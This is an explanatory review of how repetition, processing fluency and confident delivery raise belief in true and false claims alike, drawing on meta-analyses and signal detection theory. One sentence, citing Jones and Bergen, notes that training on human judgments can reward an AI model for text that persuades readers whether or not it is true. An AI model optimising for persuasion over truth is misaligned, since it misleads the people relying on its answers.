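# Persuasion by repetition, fluency and expressed confidence, and what it does to the advantage of true claims

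## What makes a route to persuasion insensitive to truth?

Persuasion changes what people believe or do by influencing how they think, rather than by forcing them. Evidence and argument can persuade people, but so can several features of a message that have little to do with its evidence. Psychologists have studied three of these closely: whether people have seen or heard the claim before, how easily they take it in, and how sure the speaker sounds.

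The sentence "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials" is false. The capybara is a South American rodent that looks like an enormous guinea pig, and the largest marsupial is the red kangaroo. The psychologist Lynn Hasher and her colleagues used the sentence in a 1977 experiment, which Hassan and Barber (2021) describe in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*.

A persuader has some easy ways to make a stranger more likely to believe a false claim, such as "The capybara is the biggest marsupial". One is to repeat it. People tend to rate a claim as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Another is to word it simply. The sentence above is easier to read than "Among marsupials it is the capybara that attains the greatest dimensions". How easy something feels to read, understand or recall is called its processing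 fluency, and greater fluency also raises perceived truth. Hassan and Barber mention easy-to-read fonts and easily understood speech as further examples. The persuader can also replace "I think" with "without question", because many listeners take a speaker's confidence as a sign that the speaker is right, a habit known as the confidence heuristic.

Repetition, simple wording and a confident tone add no facts about capybaras. They could make people believe a false claim about capybaras more readily, and could do the same, to the same degree, for the true claim "The capybara is the largest of the rodents".

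A route to persuasion is insensitive to truth if it changes belief in false claims about as much as belief in true ones. To test for this, an experimenter takes two claims that are as alike as possible except that one is true, such as "the capybara is a rodent" and "the capybara is a marsupial", gives both the same treatment, and compares how much belief in each rises. Looking the animal up in an encyclopedia is sensitive to truth, since it raises belief in the rodent claim and lowers belief in the marsupial claim. Argument falls somewhere in between, because a listener can challenge the marsupial claim by asking where the pouch is, but a good enough talker may persuade them anyway.

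Insensitivity to truth comes in degrees and is separate from persuasive strength. A route can affect belief in true and false claims equally and still barely persuade anyone.

### Useful cues and honest persuaders

A truth-insensitive route to persuasion can still rest on a useful cue. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, observe that repetition by itself gives a reader "no new, probative information" about a claim. In the same passage, they call it apt to infer truth from repetition in a world where most of what people come across is true.

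Both remarks can be right. Suppose that 90 of every 100 claims someone has heard before are true, but only half of the claims new to them are. Having heard a claim before is then decent evidence that it is true. But the ten false claims feel just as familiar as the ninety true ones, so they get the same boost in credibility. How informative familiarity is depends on which claims are in circulation, while the route's sensitivity to truth depends on how the listener responds to familiarity. Someone who spreads enough falsehoods can therefore make familiarity uninformative without changing the listener at all.

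The colour of the type, if chosen by a coin toss, would carry no information about whether a claim is true. Readers have trouble telling uninformative cues from informative ones. A coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one, so ease can reflect something that bears on truth, but repetition and sharper colour contrast also produce ease. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people are more sensitive to the feeling of ease than to its source.

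Whether a speaker is lying is a separate question from whether the route is sensitive to truth. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of persuasion by AI language models, cite a widely accepted definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker does not believe, made to get someone else to believe it. A health department that puts a true slogan on every bus in the city is honest but uses a truth-insensitive route. Someone who sincerely believes a false claim about the capybara and states it with total conviction is not lying either. A swindler with forged accounts is lying, but the route is sensitive to truth because the buyer can check the accounts, and false accounts are more likely than true ones to fail the check.

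People can even use false statements to argue for true conclusions. In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), one person arguing for a correct answer said that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". It is unclear whether the person was mistaken or made it up.

Manipulation is more closely related to truth-insensitive persuasion. Jones and Bergen define it as covert persuasion that exploits weaknesses in how people decide, and contrast it with rational persuasion, which works by open argument. They allow that there may be no clear line between the two. The selective use of facts, for example, is hard to classify. Repeating a falsehood until it sounds familiar would often count as manipulation, but a route to persuasion can be insensitive to truth without secrecy or a manipulator. A rumour that someone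 hears from three different friends gains credibility from repetition even though nobody planned it.

### Discernment and response bias

Suppose a reader calls 40% of false claims true. The reader may be bad at telling true claims from false ones, or may say "true" to most claims. We can't tell which from the reader's answers to false claims alone.

Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, separate the explanations by sorting answers into four kinds. Calling a true claim true is a hit, and calling a false claim true is a false alarm. Calling a true claim false is a miss, and calling a false claim false is a correct rejection. A reader who cannot tell the difference will have plenty of misses to go with the false alarms. A reader who accepts nearly everything will have plenty of hits instead. Hubeny and colleagues speak of low truth sensitivity in the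 one case and a low acceptance threshold in the other. (They also measure myside bias, an easier threshold for claims that suit the reader's own views, which matters for politics and hardly at all for capybaras.)

The more general terms are discernment, which is how well a person's ratings separate true claims from false ones, and response bias, which is a tendency to call claims true, or to call them false, whether or not they are. Hubeny and colleagues cite earlier work in which people tend to accept claims, presumably because most of what they encounter is true. However, *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of how people judge headlines, found scepticism towards true news.

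Signal detection theory, a mathematical theory from the study of the senses, illustrates this with a line running from "feels false" on the left to "feels true" on the right. Each claim lands somewhere on the line when a person reads it. The true claims form a bell curve, and the false claims form another further left. The curves overlap because some false claims feel truer than some true ones. The reader sets a cut-off on the line and judges any claim to the right of it to be true.

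The distance between the peaks of the two curves, counted in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average), is called d', pronounced "d-prime". It measures discernment. A second quantity, c, measures response bias by where the cut-off sits relative to the curves. With H for the share of true claims that the reader calls true, and F for the share of false claims that the reader calls true, the formulas are:

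d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. When c is zero, the reader leans neither way, and when it is negative, the reader leans towards "true".

*The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* gives a toy example about judging sentences, and its numbers also work for judging claims. If a reader calls 20 of 25 true claims and 10 of 25 false claims true, the hit rate (H) is 80% and the false-alarm rate (F) is 40%. Then z(H) is 0.842, z(F) is −0.253, and the difference between them, d', is 1.095.

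Suppose the reader had seen all fifty claims the week before, so each one feels truer by half a standard deviation. Both curves shift right by that amount, and the cut-off stays the same. The table compares this result with what would happen if only the true claims felt truer.

| | Before | Equal lift to true and false claims | Lift to true claims only |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims called true | 80% | 91% | 91% |
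| False claims called true | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| d' (discernment) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| c (response bias) | −0.29 | −0.79 | −0.54 |
| All claims judged correctly | 70% | 66% | 76% |

The equal lift moves answers towards "true" and leaves d' where it was. That is the signature of a truth-insensitive route.

In this example, repetition lifted the perceived truth of true and false claims equally. Acceptance of false claims rose by 20 points and acceptance of true claims by only 11 because most of the true claims were already past the cut-off. The fair comparison is therefore between shifts in perceived truth. An equal lift also doesn't always reduce accuracy. A more sceptical reader with the same d', who began by calling 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones true, would end at about 77% and 37%, and would be right 70% of the time both before and after.

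An unchanged d' can't be used to determine whether the claims seem truer to people or people have merely become readier to say "true". Many researchers studying perception have wrongly taken it to mean that only the responses changed, and Witt, Taylor and colleagues explain the mistake in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. They simulated the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer with outward-pointing tails than with inward-pointing ones. The simulated observers sorted 5 cm lines from 7 cm lines, with the cut-off fixed at 6 cm, and the tails made both lengths look longer or both look shorter. The effect appeared entirely in c and not in d', although the tails had changed how long the lines looked and the cut-off had stayed the same.

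Sliding both curves to the right produces the same answers as sliding the cut-off to the left, so we can't tell from the answers alone which happened. A measured "response bias" may therefore reflect a sincere change of belief, since someone who has read the capybara sentence twice may well think it truer.

Discernment and response bias can also change independently in real data. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports one such result. Repetition tends to give the opposite pattern. In *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, it raised the perceived accuracy of true information and misinformation by amounts that did not differ significantly.

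Experiments on these cues measure belief on different scales, so pooling their results requires a common unit. One such unit is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. If two classes sit the same exam and average 74 and 70, each with a standard deviation of 10, then g is just under 0.4. That is close to the 0.37 that Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) estimate for repetition in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*.

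### The truth advantage

Discernment describes how someone sorts true claims from false ones, but not what happens when someone else tries to change their mind. For that, the useful measure is the truth advantage, which is how much more persuasive it is to argue for a true claim than for a comparable false one. If persuaders persuade 70% of listeners when they defend the right answer to a question and 50% when they defend the wrong one, the truth advantage is 20 percentage points.

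The true and false claims must be comparable because true claims are often more plausible or better known to begin with, and a careless comparison would credit the arguments with that existing difference. One remedy is to use questions with two possible answers and assign persuaders to argue for the right or wrong one, as Jones and colleagues did. Discernment can also exist without any truth advantage. For example, a zoologist will sort the capybara claims correctly because she knows the answer, but she may be no better than anyone else at resisting a clever false argument about tax law.

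True positions may be easier to argue for than false ones. Jones and colleagues, who cite John Stuart Mill among others for this idea, suggest that people defending a false position may run into contradictions more easily, or have to rely on faulty reasoning that a listener can catch. People trust jury trials, legislative debates and published exchanges between scientists and their critics partly because they expect reflection, discussion and the hearing of arguments to favour whoever is right, at least on average. Developers of AI systems make a related assumption when they use human judgments to train their models and check the answers. Jones and Bergen warn that such training can directly reward a model for producing text that persuades its readers, which amounts to rewarding true text only to the extent that readers can tell true from false.

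Jones and colleagues found that true claims had an advantage only under certain conditions, chiefly when listeners were already confident in their own answer.

A truth-insensitive route can shrink a true claim's relative advantage even when it raises belief in true and false claims equally. Suppose argument alone raises belief in the true rodent claim by 12 points on a 100-point scale and belief in the false marsupial claim by 6. If both persuaders then repeat themselves, and repetition adds 5 points for each, the totals are 17 and 11. The gap is still 6 points, but the false claim now gains about two-thirds as much belief as the true one, up from half, and more people will end up believing it. The gap also stays the same only if both sides repeat themselves equally often, and a persuader with a false claim and a large budget has no reason to stop at the other side's level of repetition.

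## How much does repetition raise belief in true and false claims?

The first experiment on this question took four weeks. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave people 60 plausible but obscure statements about politics, sport, the arts and other subjects, and asked how certain they were that each was true or false. The true ones included "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and the false ones included the capybara sentence. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later paper on repeated opinions, notes that the experimenters also classed as true the claim that when a Malaysian man goes to jail for drunkenness, his wife goes with him.

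Hasher and colleagues had the same people rate statements in three sessions, held two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. Ratings of the repeated statements rose over the sessions, while ratings of the others didn't change. The rise was significant for both true and false statements, and Hassan and Barber add that its size did not depend on whether a statement was true.

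Most later experiments took place in a single session. Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, used a typical modern design. They had at least 23 people rate each of 404 trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). They kept 80 with average ratings between 3 and 4, half of them true. One of the true statements was "The actor Keanu Reeves was born in Lebanon."

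In the exposure phase, participants sorted 20 of these statements into subjects such as geography or science. A dozen extra statements before and after made the 20 harder to remember. Participants then spent ten minutes on a nonverbal task. In the test phase, they rated the truth of the 20 statements they had sorted and 20 new ones. The illusory truth effect is the average rating of the repeated statements minus the average rating of the new ones.

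Researchers usually rotate which statements they repeat, so that a statement new to one participant is familiar to another. Otherwise, the repeated statements might happen to be more believable to begin with, and researchers could mistake that difference for an effect of repetition.

### The average effect

Ye and colleagues pooled 366 comparisons of this kind from 182 studies, which appeared between 1977 and 2025 and had 31,184 participants. The average effect was g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves a statement from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. This average reflects a single earlier exposure, because Ye and colleagues left out studies that showed people a statement several times before the test. Henderson and colleagues found an average gain of 0.45 points across 17 recent studies that used six-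 or seven-point scales.

The published record probably overstates the effect. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, catalogued 181 studies and found 129 that reported an overall test of the effect. Of these, 124 (96%) were positive. Without selection, the average study would need a 96% chance of detecting the effect to produce that rate, and estimates for psychology as a whole are below 50%. But unpublished studies were positive about as often as published ones, so journals rejecting null results can't fully explain the high rate.

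Ye and colleagues found another sign of selection. Small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, and small studies with null or negative results were rarer than expected by chance. They corrected for this by relating each effect to the imprecision of its estimate, then estimating the effect in a perfectly precise study. The figure of 0.37 includes this correction, and the uncorrected average is higher. The method is less accurate when effects vary a lot between studies, as they do here.

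The best evidence that publication bias doesn't explain the whole effect is *The Trajectory of Truth*, by Henderson, Simons and Barr. It is a Registered Report, which means that the journal agreed to publish it before anyone knew the results. Of the 567 participants analyzed, 85% gave repeated statements higher ratings on average. The effect therefore seems real, though its exact size is less certain.

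In an earlier meta-analysis of 51 studies, published in 2010, Dechêne, Stahl, Hansen and Wänke found somewhat larger effects. The average effect was about 0.39 when studies compared a statement's rating with its own earlier rating, as the 1977 study did, and about 0.5 when they compared repeated statements with new ones. Ye and colleagues used only comparisons with new statements, so their 0.37 should be compared with the 0.5.

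Both meta-analyses had to fill in missing standard deviations. In the 2010 analysis, 23 of the 51 studies didn't report one. Henderson, Westwood and Simons had planned a new meta-analysis but abandoned it because they thought so much guesswork would make it invalid. Ye and colleagues went ahead, although standard deviations were missing for 136 of their 366 effects. They also tried filling the gaps with the smallest and largest values reported in other studies, and the average effect varied only from 0.35 to 0.44.

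Variation around the average of 0.37 is a bigger problem for predicting the effect of repeating a particular claim. Based on the variances that Ye and colleagues report, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45 across comparisons, which is larger than the average. If they follow a bell curve, about one in five is below zero. Some of those negative effects come from experiments that marked statements as false when people first saw them, and differences in the spread of participants' ratings may exaggerate the variation, but the average still covers quite different situations.

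### True claims against false ones

The table gives the averages that Ye and colleagues found for different kinds of claim and repetition.

| | Hedges' g | 95% interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.56 | 83 |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.42 | 81 |
| Unverifiable statements | 0.31 | 0.12 to 0.49 | 12 |
| Ordinary statements, mostly trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
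| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 12 |
| Same wording | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 350 |
| Reworded | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 | 16 |
| Test immediately afterwards | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.56 | 135 |
| Minutes to a day later | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.43 | 138 |
| Two days to a week later | 0.36 | 0.21 to 0.50 | 47 |
| More than a week later | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 | 41 |

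In the top two rows, which matter most for the truth advantage, repetition raised belief in true statements by 0.46 and in false ones by 0.33. When Ye and colleagues controlled for the other differences between studies, they found no significant difference in repetition's effect on true, false and unverifiable statements. The share of true statements in an experiment didn't matter either.

The gap between 0.46 and 0.33 could easily come from something other than truth, because these are raw averages of whichever studies were available for each. Experiments on fake news, for example, naturally use false statements, and headlines show a weaker effect than trivia. More than half of the 366 effects are missing from these rows, mostly because the original researchers reported true and false statements together.

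However, failing to find a difference doesn't establish that there is none. If we treat the two averages as independent, the 95% interval for the gap of 0.13 runs from about zero to 0.27, so repetition might help true claims a little more. But even if we take the raw averages at face value, a false claim gets about 70% of the boost that a true one does.

Experiments that show true and false statements to the same people are a better guide, because this keeps both the participants and the procedure constant. The 1977 experiment did this, as did *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, where repetition raised ratings of misinformation by 4.4 points on the rating scale and ratings of true information by 3.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because the gains don't consistently favour true claims, repetition seems to raise belief about equally whether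 a claim is true or false, at least for the kind of claim these experiments use.

That last condition matters because researchers choose claims so that people can't tell which are true. Henderson, Simons and Barr first tested 240 statements on a separate group and kept the 64 true and 64 false ones with average ratings nearest the middle of the scale. They left truth out of their analysis because they had no reason to expect it to matter. Hassan and Barber used only true statements, partly for the same reason and partly to avoid planting false beliefs in participants.

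If someone has no idea whether Keanu Reeves comes from Lebanon, hearing twice that he does will probably have the same effect on their belief whether or not it is true. The equal gains in belief for true and false claims show that repetition doesn't supply the missing information. They are much weaker evidence about claims on which people already know something.

### Claims that almost nobody believes

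Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, tested whether a claim can be too absurd for repetition to raise belief in it. They had 409 people rate how interesting some statements were, answer a short questionnaire, and then rate the accuracy of those statements and some new ones. Four of the statements were absurd, such as "The earth is a perfect square", four were obviously true, such as that the universe has more than fifty stars, and twenty were obscure trivia, half true and half false.

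Repetition raised the ratings of the obscure trivia, both true and false. It did not significantly change the ratings of the absurd statements or the obvious truths. Pennycook and colleagues concluded that extreme implausibility is a limit on the illusory truth effect.

The null result could also mean that the rating scale hides a gain. Suppose, using signal detection theory's fixed cut-off again, that repetition makes every claim feel truer by 0.3 standard deviations. Acceptance would then rise from 50% to 62% for a claim that half of people already accepted, but only from 1% to about 2% for a claim that almost everyone rejected. An experimenter would notice the twelve-point rise and probably miss the one-point rise, although repetition had the same effect on the feeling of truth. Gains for obvious truths are also hard to detect, because nearly everyone already accepts them.

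Bowes and Fazio (2026) tested this idea on conspiracy theories in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* An earlier experiment by other researchers had found that repetition raised belief in trivia about four times as much as belief in conspiracy claims, but people had found the conspiracy claims less believable to begin with. Bowes and Fazio therefore paired 36 conspiracy claims with 36 equally believable false trivia claims. For instance, they paired the claim that vaccines contain tiny mind-control devices with the claim that a hurricane is a cyclone that occurs over land. Both had average ratings of about 1.6 out of 6.

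With the claims matched in this way, one repetition raised the average rating of the conspiracy claims from 2.83 to 2.91 and of the trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. The difference between these gains was just short of statistically significant in the main analysis and just significant in a second one. So matching removed much of the fourfold difference, but perhaps not all of it.

This supports the idea that the scale hides some of the effect, but it can't show that people who read about the square earth twice became slightly more open to it. After one repetition, a hidden gain would hardly matter to a persuader, since nearly everyone still rejects the claim. It would matter if hidden gains built up over many repetitions, but Pennycook and colleagues showed their absurd statements only once before the test, so they couldn't check for this.

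Very few false claims in circulation are as implausible as the claim that the earth is square. The same paper reports experiments with real fake-news headlines from the 2016 American election, shown as they had appeared on Facebook. In earlier work, people had judged headlines like these accurate only about 18% of the time. Seeing a headline once before still made people rate it as more accurate, both in the same session and a week later.

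### Beyond trivia and students

Three-quarters of the studies in the systematic map used trivia, and more than half had students as participants. The studies came from 12 Western countries, with none from Asia, Africa or Latin America. Ye and colleagues, who had five more years of research to search, found one article from Asia and one from South America, so nobody knows whether the effect is the same size in most of the world.

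We have a little more evidence about materials. The average effect for headlines, 0.17, is less than half that for ordinary statements, and the difference was significant even after Ye and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies. They suggest that researchers didn't choose the headlines to be ambiguous, as they do with trivia, and that the look of a social media post may put readers on their guard. Their first suggestion is the same point about the ends of the scale, since a headline that most readers already reject has less room to show an effect.

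Some of the most realistic evidence comes from Lyons (2023), who analysed three nationally representative American surveys. People rated real political headlines in two rounds about two weeks apart, and half of the headlines in the second round were repeats. The effect of having seen a headline before increased with age and was strongest in people over 60. The age difference appeared to be largest for false news, but it was still quite small. Hassan and Barber also found a larger effect in older participants, while Henderson, Simons and Barr found no overall relationship with age in a sample with no one over 65.

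Opposing opinions don't seem to block the effect either, according to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*.

The standard experiment is poor at identifying which people are most susceptible to repetition. Calio and colleagues ran it twice on the same 166 people, a week apart, and a person's score in the first session barely predicted their score in the second. They attribute this to the measure, which takes the difference between two short sets of ratings and is mostly noise for any one person. Some people may well be consistently more susceptible than others, but these scores would not identify them.

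Outside the laboratory, people rarely encounter a claim twice in identical words, but only eight studies in the systematic map reworded statements, while 148 repeated them exactly. The 16 effects for reworded statements that Ye and colleagues collected average 0.63, compared with 0.36 for exact repetition, but the difference wasn't significant after adjustment. With so few effects, it is safest to conclude that a persuader can vary the wording without clearly weakening the effect of repetition.

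### How long it lasts

The 2010 meta-analysis found no relationship between the size of the effect and the time between exposure and test. The averages in the newer meta-analysis also show no steady decline over time. This is puzzling, since every common explanation of the effect relies on memory, and memories fade. But nearly all of these comparisons are between studies that used different statements and tasks, which could mask a decline.

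Henderson, Simons and Barr removed the differences by following the same people. Participants sorted 64 statements by subject, then rated some of them, mixed with new ones, in each of four tests over a month. Each old statement appeared in only one test, so no rating could influence a later rating of the same statement.

| Time since exposure | Repeated statements | New statements | Gain on a 7-point scale |
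|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

The gain from repetition had shrunk by more than two-fifths after a day and by about four-fifths after a month, when it was still clearly above zero. The share of people who gave repeated statements higher ratings fell from 75% to 61%.

This is much better evidence about how the effect changes over time than a comparison across studies, although it comes from one experiment that tested British adults on obscure trivia. The result also means that the usual single-session experiment measures the effect near its peak. A persuader who shows people a claim once, a month before they need to act on it, should expect a much smaller effect than the laboratory average.

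### How many repetitions it takes

A persuader can show people a claim more than once, but 85% of the studies in the systematic map showed each statement only once before the test, so most of the research is little help in estimating the effect of further repetition. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, 51 people saw trivia statements up to 9 times in a session of about an hour. In their second, 57 people saw them up to 27 times. Both groups rated how true the statements were a week later, on a scale from 1 to 6.

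| Earlier showings | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

The first showing raised belief the most, and later ones added less and less. Belief didn't differ significantly between 9, 18 and 27 showings. Hassan and Barber fitted a straight line and a logarithmic curve to each participant's data, and the curve fitted better on average in both experiments.

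In both experiments, a logarithmic curve fitted to the averages in the table rises by a little under a quarter of a point each time the number of encounters doubles, counting the test itself as an encounter. On such a curve, going from two encounters to four adds as much belief as going from 16 to 32. The fit is rough, because the first showing added more than twice the fitted amount.

In the second experiment, one showing raised the average rating by 0.62 points, and the next 26 together raised it by another 0.61. A campaign with 27,000 showings would therefore add about fourteen times as much belief in total by showing the claim once to each of 27,000 people as by showing it 27 times to each of 1,000 people. Each person would gain 0.62 points in the first case and 1.23 in the second.

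The same arithmetic limits how much a big budget can sway any one listener. If someone hears a true claim once and a false one 27 times, belief in the false claim rises about twice as much. This assumes that false claims follow the same curve as true ones, the only kind Hassan and Barber tested. A rival with less to spend may still get much of the available benefit just by being heard. But the first showing of a false claim also brings half the gain of 27, before anyone has had time to answer it.

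A campaign also has to overcome forgetting. Hassan and Barber tested people at only one delay, a week, so we don't know whether the effect of 27 showings lasts longer than the effect of a single showing. They also put all the showings into one session. Spreading them over days might work better, as it often does for learning, and Hassan and Barber mention preliminary results of their own that suggest it does.

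Repetition can also make people suspicious. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of the microcredit system. The interview included, between one and seven times, the statement that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations. Repetition made the statement more believable, but it also made readers suspect that the founder was trying to persuade them. They trusted him less, which offset some of the gain in belief. People rating trivia in a psychology experiment have little reason for such suspicion, so the flat end of Hassan and Barber's curve may overstate how well many repetitions would persuade a real audience. In advertising, people's attitudes to a product tend to improve over about the first ten exposures and then get worse.

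## Why does a claim that is easy to process seem true?

The usual explanation of the illusory truth effect is that people find a claim easier to read the second time and mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Henderson (2021), in *Dispelling illusions of truth*, calls this the dominant explanation.

People process a sentence faster when they have read it before or when it is printed in clear type, and this faster processing produces a feeling of ease. They then take that feeling as information about the sentence, without noticing that it came from the earlier reading or the clear type. Psychologists call this last step misattribution.

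People have some reason to connect ease with truth. Henderson lists five questions, from the psychologist Norbert Schwarz, that people may ask about a claim: whether it fits what they already know, whether it is coherent, whether there is evidence for it, whether the source is credible, and whether other people agree. They can answer each one slowly, by checking, or quickly, by feel. A claim that fits what someone knows is easy to take in, so the quick answer is often right.

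Researchers can test the links separately. If the first link holds, people should respond faster to repeated statements and to clearly printed ones, and they do. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015), participants took an average of 3.7 seconds to judge repeated statements and 4.4 seconds to judge new ones. They took an average of 3.9 seconds when the statements were printed in strong colours and 4.2 seconds when the colours were pale.

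The second link involves a feeling, and people notice a feeling mostly when it changes. Repetition should therefore have a larger effect when people see repeated and new statements together than when every statement is a repeat. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.38 in studies that showed each person both kinds, and 0.17 in studies that showed one group only repeats and another group only new statements. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it wasn't significant, and the lower figure comes from only five effects.

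The third link is that people who notice where the ease comes from should stop trusting it. The evidence supports this link less well. Silva and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Bacon in which people rated statements as truer when they thought they had seen them before, whether or not they had. And in the month-long experiment by Henderson, Simons and Barr, the effect of repetition was largest immediately after the exposure phase, when people had the best chance of spotting the repeats. The ease was probably greatest then too, which could have hidden some discounting. But people can remember seeing a sentence ten minutes ago without realising that this is why it now sounds right. They may even take the memory as evidence that the sentence is true.

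If repetition makes a claim seem truer by making it easier to process, anything else that makes a claim easier to process should also make it seem truer, even the first time someone reads it.

### Ease without repetition

*Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists many things that make information easier to take in, including sharp contrast between text and background, legible handwriting, clear sound and a familiar accent. Colour contrast is among the simplest to test, because an experimenter can change it without changing the words.

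In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, in colours that were easy or difficult to read. People called the less visible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the highly visible ones true significantly more often. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, a later paper, this happened whether or not the statements were true. Silva and colleagues put the effect at 0.13 standard deviations, about a quarter of their average for repetition.

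Later results vary widely. Silva and colleagues report an effect of 0.51 from a 2008 experiment by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke, but no significant overall effect of easy-to-read lettering in a 2006 study by Parks and Toth. In the 2008 experiment, clear print raised belief when it came as a surprise after several faint statements. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to reproduce this in two online experiments. People read the high-contrast statements faster but didn't rate them as truer, with or without the surprise. Aktepe and Heck then combined their data with the published studies and concluded that the contrast effect may be less robust than researchers had thought. This is a problem for the fluency account, because easier reading didn't produce the expected change in belief.

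Rhyme also makes a sentence easier to process. In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh took unfamiliar rhyming sayings (30 of them, according to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*) and wrote a second version of each that kept the meaning but not the rhyme. For example, "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" became "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". People judged the rhyming versions to be more accurate descriptions of human behaviour.

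The advantage of rhyme shrank when McGlone and Tofighbakhsh cautioned people to separate a saying's form from its content. The third link predicts this, because the caution drew attention to the source of the ease. People may also have inferred from the caution which answer the experimenters would think sensible.

Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, paired claims with pictures that were related to them but gave no evidence for them. In their first experiment, 92 students in New Zealand saw the names of 80 celebrities, half fairly familiar and half obscure. Half the names came with a photograph of the person at work. For each name, some students had three seconds to decide whether "This famous person is alive" was true, while others judged "This famous person is dead" under the same time limit.

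The photographs made students more likely to say "true" about the obscure celebrities, whether the claim was that the person was alive or dead. A picture of someone at a podium might reasonably suggest that the person is alive, but it can't be good evidence for both claims. A repeat with 48 Canadian students gave the same result, and in a third experiment brief written descriptions of the photographs worked about as well as the photographs. In a fourth, pictures also raised belief in trivia claims, such as the claim that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches, which appeared beside a photograph of macadamia nuts.

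These results were consistent across four experiments with a total of 264 students, though they come from a single team. They don't show that ease of processing was the cause. Newman and colleagues suggest that a picture may make related thoughts come to mind more easily, or may supply details that people turn into flimsy evidence. For example, the same photograph of a politician might look old to someone asking whether he is dead and recent to someone asking whether he is alive. Newman and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right.

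The weakest evidence concerns concrete wording. In 2010, Hansen and Wänke reported that people believed "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" more readily than "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens". Both sentences are false, because Lessing wrote the play. They proposed that a verb such as "wrote" calls up a vivid picture and so is easier to process. The effect was 0.48 standard deviations of the within-person difference, but it came from 46 people, and the 95% interval ran from 0.19 to 0.78.

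Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment with about five times as many people. They preregistered the study and worked out its details with one of the original researchers. On a six-point scale, 246 students tested in person rated concrete statements 3.57 on average and abstract ones 3.54. For 220 people tested online, the averages were 3.66 and 3.63. The effect sizes were 0.08 and 0.11. Neither was significant, and both intervals lay below half of the original effect.

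Other small changes in wording may still matter. FORRT's *Less is more*, an entry in a database of replications, describes seven studies by Skylark (2021) in which people judged "A is more than B" to be truer than "B is less than A", though the two mean the same thing. The database classes the outcome as mixed. Henderson takes the failure of the concreteness effect as a reason to be sceptical of other effects that depend on subtle changes, and the results on colour contrast partly support her.

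### Teaching people that ease means false

Even if ease affects belief, people could be born treating it as a sign of truth or could learn to do so. In 2007, the psychologist Christian Unkelbach tried to teach people the opposite. According to Silva and colleagues, participants judged easy statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and were told whether their answers were right. The true statements always appeared in pale colours, which made them harder to read than the false ones, which appeared in strong colours.

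People then judged obscure statements, such as "Methuselah was the grandfather of Noah", without feedback. They now judged pale statements true more often than clear ones. In another of Unkelbach's experiments, the training used colour but the test used repetition. People rated new statements as truer than repeated ones, so the short training had apparently reversed the illusory truth effect.

If a short lesson can teach people to take ease as a sign that a claim is false, they probably also learned to take it as a sign of truth. Everyday life could teach this, since people tend to respond faster to true statements than to false ones. This doesn't settle whether ease is a reasonable guide to truth.

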